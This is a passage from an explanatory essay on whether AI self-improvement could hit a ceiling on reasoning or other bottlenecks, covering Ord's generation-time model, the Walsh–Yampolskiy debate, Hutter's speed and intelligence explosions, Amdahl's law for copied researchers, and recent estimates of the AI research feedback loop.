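| The type of hardware | The best possible silicon chip may fall far short of what physics allows | A new kind of computer |
| The type of algorithm | The best possible neural network may use its computation poorly | A new kind of algorithm |
| Training data | Few records exist of unspoken skills and local circumstances | New data |
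| The starting system | The first AI to improve itself may have flaws that stall the process | A better starting system |

Only the first of these is a ceiling on reasoning in general. Ord observes that any of the others could stop an explosion in AI capabilities well before it reached that ceiling, although discussions sometimes assume it would continue until then. AI progress could therefore level off while both AI systems and people are still far from the best possible reasoner.

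### How a ceiling changes the growth of AI

Ord models AI research as a loop in which each AI system helps to build the next. He calls the time for one trip around the loop the *generation time*. Many earlier models treat improvement as continuous, and in some of them capability reaches infinity on a definite date, which mathematicians call a singularity. In Ord's model this requires two things:

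- The generation times must shrink so quickly that infinitely many of them fit into a finite period.
- The improvements must add up to more than any fixed amount, although each one may be small.

In 1985, Ray Solomonoff described a case that meets both conditions. Suppose AI researchers run on computers and take two years to double the speed of those computers. The next doubling then takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. All the doublings together take four years.

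Ord doubts that real generation times can shrink like this, because building a chip factory or training a large model takes some minimum time. If each trip around the loop takes at least a month and improves capability by 10 percent, capability can at most roughly triple each year, which is very fast but still ordinary exponential growth.

A ceiling breaks the second condition, so it rules out a singularity however short the generations become. It may have almost no effect at first. In a common model of growth under a ceiling M, capability A grows at the rate

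kA(1 − A/M).

The ceiling slows growth by only 1 percent when A is 1 percent of M, but by half when A is half of M. A forecaster who measures only the early part of the curve therefore can't tell how high the ceiling is.

The ceiling doesn't determine how soon AI gets close to it. Suppose AI starts at 1 on some scale, the ceiling is 10, and each generation closes half the remaining gap. Seven generations close more than 99 percent of it. That takes seven years if each generation takes a year, but just under two years if the first takes a year and each later one takes half as long as the one before.

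Ord expects growth to speed up as AI replaces human labour and the generation time falls, continue at a fast exponential rate once the generation time can fall no further, and then level off near a ceiling. He also warns that AI research could become dangerously fast without any explosion. If AI made research ten times as fast and the pace then held steady, a decade of progress at the human pace would take one year.

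### Do diminishing returns stop the process?

The computer scientist Toby Walsh had argued a decade earlier, in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016), that runaway growth might never happen. He expected machines to surpass people within 30 or 40 years, but not to improve themselves exponentially after that. One of his reasons was diminishing returns. If each improvement is half the size of the last, a system can improve itself forever without becoming more than twice as intelligent as it was at the start.

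Yampolskiy (2017), in *The Singularity May Be Near*, replied that diminishing returns can still add up without limit. For example, the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + … eventually passes every number. He is right that diminishing returns don't prove there is a ceiling, but growth without a ceiling can still be slow. The sum needs 12,367 terms to pass 10, which would take more than a thousand years at one improvement a month.

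Walsh thought another of the strongest arguments was that being good at a task differs from being good at improving one's own ability. He pointed out that deep learning had become much better at recognising speech, but people still had to improve its algorithms. Yampolskiy called this probably Walsh's strongest objection. He answered that a system better than people at everything would also be better at AI research, and so would improve its successors if improvement was possible. But Chollet and his critics disagree about whether much improvement is possible.

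Walsh's example is now dated. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company delegates a growing share of AI development to AI systems, which speeds up its work, but that no system can yet design and develop its successor entirely on its own.

Walsh saw no reason to think that people are close to the limits of intelligence, but little reason to think that the limits are far above human level. Yampolskiy replied that the limits may be too distant to matter in practice. Neither gave evidence of how far away the limits are.

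### Faster minds and better minds

Walsh also argued that speed alone isn't enough, since a dog that thought faster would still be unlikely to play chess. Hutter's *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012) had already distinguished a *speed explosion*, a rapid increase in computation, from an *intelligence explosion*, a rapid rise in intelligence far beyond the human level. Hutter imagined a society of minds inside a computer and considered several ways it could use extra computing power.

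If the computer speeds up the minds and their surroundings equally, the inhabitants notice nothing, while people outside see the same events happen faster. If it speeds up only the minds, they can think longer about each observation and will probably make better decisions, though perhaps only up to a limit set by how much information they have. If it adds more minds, none of them becomes more capable, but the larger society may still invent things faster. Hutter doubted that groups become steadily more intelligent as they grow, and saw no clear link between the number of people involved in a decision and its quality.

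Hutter also considered what an upper bound on intelligence would mean. In a world consisting only of tic-tac-toe games, a mind that played perfectly could become faster but not better. In chess, players can keep getting closer to perfect play without reaching it. If perfect play scores 1 and a player scores I, a rise in I from 0.99 to 0.999 is small, but on the scale 1/(1 − I) it is a rise from 100 to 1,000. Hutter found the original scale more plausible, though he noted that a tiny advantage might decide which of two rivals survives.

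Hutter doubted that people are already near the bound, but he couldn't rule it out. If they are, as Chollet thinks, a speed explosion is still possible but an intelligence explosion is not.

### What copies can do

Noah Smith's argument that machines could transform the economy because their owners can copy them doesn't depend on an intelligence explosion either. Boaz Barak, a theoretical computer scientist, made a similar point in a 2017 blog post about Chollet's essay of that year. He wrote that even simulated people of average ability would speed up scientific discovery if there were more of them and they worked faster. But he thought it more likely that progress would keep accelerating because people use each generation of tools to build better ones.

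A standard economic model shows how copying could speed up AI research while reasoning quality stays the same. Let A be the efficiency of AI software, so that doubling A lets the same computers run twice as many AI researchers. With L researchers, the rate of progress in A is proportional to

L^λ × A^(1 − β).

The number λ is usually below 1, because researchers duplicate one another's work. If λ is 0.5, a hundred times as many researchers make progress only ten times as fast. β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. When AI does all the research on a fixed set of computers, L rises in proportion to A, and the rate of progress is proportional to A^(1 + λ − β). If λ is greater than β, A grows faster than exponentially. Ord calls this a labour explosion, because the number of workers grows rather than their intelligence. The model is continuous, so it leaves out the generation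 time.

The formula also ignores the order in which researchers have to do things. The computer engineer Gene Amdahl described the problem in 1967, for programs that run on several processors. If a share s of the work has to happen in sequence and N workers divide the rest evenly, the project speeds up by a factor of

1 / (s + (1 − s)/N).

The table shows the speedup when 10 percent of a project must happen in sequence. In the last column, that 10 percent is spent waiting for something like a chemical reaction or a clinical trial, so faster thinking doesn't shorten it.

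| Copies | Normal speed | Ten times as fast at everything | Ten times as fast, except for waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 5.3 |
| 10 | 5.3 | 53 | 9.2 |
| 100 | 9.2 | 92 | 9.9 |
| 1,000 | 9.9 | 99 | 10.0 |

With unlimited copies at normal speed, the project finishes at most ten times as fast. Faster copies raise that limit only if they speed up the sequential part of the work. A better reasoner can also raise it by designing a project that needs fewer experiments in a row. Halving the sequential share from 10 percent to 5 would raise the limit to twenty times.

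Copies also tend to repeat one another's mistakes. If a hundred researchers each have an independent 1 percent chance of finding an idea, the chance that at least one finds it is 63 percent. If they are identical and tend to overlook it for the same reason, the chance stays close to 1 percent. *Lossy self-improvement*, an essay on the blog Interconnects, predicts that repetition and other losses will grow as companies add computation and agents, and that progress will therefore look more linear than exponential in hindsight.

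Copying is therefore most valuable where people already know how to divide the work, as in reading scans or testing many candidate drugs. The argument that copying matters more than quality is much weaker for problems that need a long chain of experiments or an idea that none of the copies would have.

### Measurements of the feedback loop

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, tried to estimate whether AI could keep accelerating its own progress without more people or computers. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. In their model, progress keeps accelerating if the product of three numbers is greater than 1:

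- the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort, which they put at about 1 because both had roughly tripled each year
- the proportional increase in research effort from one more point on the index
- the number of points gained when algorithmic efficiency rises by a factor of about 2.7, which they put at 6.5

The middle number must therefore be more than 1/6.5, so each extra point has to raise research productivity by about 15 percent.

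They made a rough comparison using the 16-point gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8. Early studies hadn't clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive, but Anthropic engineers surveyed in 2026 reported a fourfold gain. Spread over 16 points, that is about 9 percent per point. A gain of 15 percent per point would have required a total gain of more than ninefold.

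Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. They also cite a METR survey in which technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would mean only 2 to 4 percent per point over the same gap. The feedback loop would then be about three to seven times too weak to sustain itself, roughly close to Ramez Naam's estimate of five to ten times.

This result, however, depends heavily on the tripling of algorithmic efficiency, which comes from a study of the first stage of model training. Cunningham and colleagues also list a newer estimate that efficiency across the whole training process improves tenfold each year. If research effort still triples, that estimate lowers the threshold to about 7 percent per point, and the 9 percent figure would exceed it. But OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run AI coding systems had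 grown a hundredfold in six months. If research effort is now growing much faster than algorithmic efficiency, the threshold is higher than 15 percent.

The productivity gain from each point also appears to be rising, so an average over 16 points may understate the latest gains. In a note for METR (2026), two of the paper's authors write that they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration, and that they don't find the evidence for any possible bottleneck overwhelming.

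Fast progress wouldn't prove that the feedback loop of AI improving AI sustains itself. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement (2026)* defines a reproduction number for AI research, like the one for an epidemic. When the number is above 1, the effects of small improvements grow from one development cycle to the next. In the paper's simplest model, making research more productive in general speeds up progress without changing this number. A company could therefore progress rapidly by hiring more people and buying more chips, even if its feedback loop were weak.

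### Telling a ceiling from a bottleneck

If AI progress slows, a chart of benchmark scores won't show whether the cause is a limit on reasoning or a shortage of something else. Researchers could find out more by changing one input at a time. If adding computing power or training data restores progress, that input was the bottleneck. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power for experiments. As a cheaper option, companies could ask their managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

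Evidence of a ceiling on reasoning would be that stronger models stop doing better on tasks where better answers are known to exist, even with plenty of data, time and computation. A perfect benchmark score isn't evidence of a ceiling, because it may only mean that the test has become too easy. Ord gives the example of a system's average time between mistakes. If each task takes a minute, raising reliability from 99 to 99.9 percent increases that time from 100 minutes to 1,000. At 100 percent it becomes infinite, even if the system has learned nothing outside those tasks.

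Comparing fields would also help. Cunningham and colleagues think AI progress could accelerate in software and mathematics, where programs can check the answers, but remain slow elsewhere. That pattern would point to a shortage of feedback or data rather than a general ceiling on reasoning, which should slow progress in mathematics too. Reed suspects that AI can become good at solving real-world problems only through slow practice on them, which would also make progress differ between fields.

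Hutter argues that once minds reach an upper bound, they can differ only in speed and in the information they have. This suggests a way to test whether people are close to that bound. If they are, experts with the same information as an AI system and far more time should be able to match its results. The experts would have to find the solutions themselves rather than follow the system's reasoning afterwards, because it is usually easier to understand a solution than to find one. A few failures wouldn't settle the question, since the experts might need centuries.

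Ord suggests that governments could require AI companies to report their generation times. If generations stop getting shorter but each one brings as much improvement as before, the limit is on how fast the loop can run. If they keep getting shorter but bring less and less improvement, the cause could be a ceiling on reasoning, but it could also be a shortage of data or computing power.
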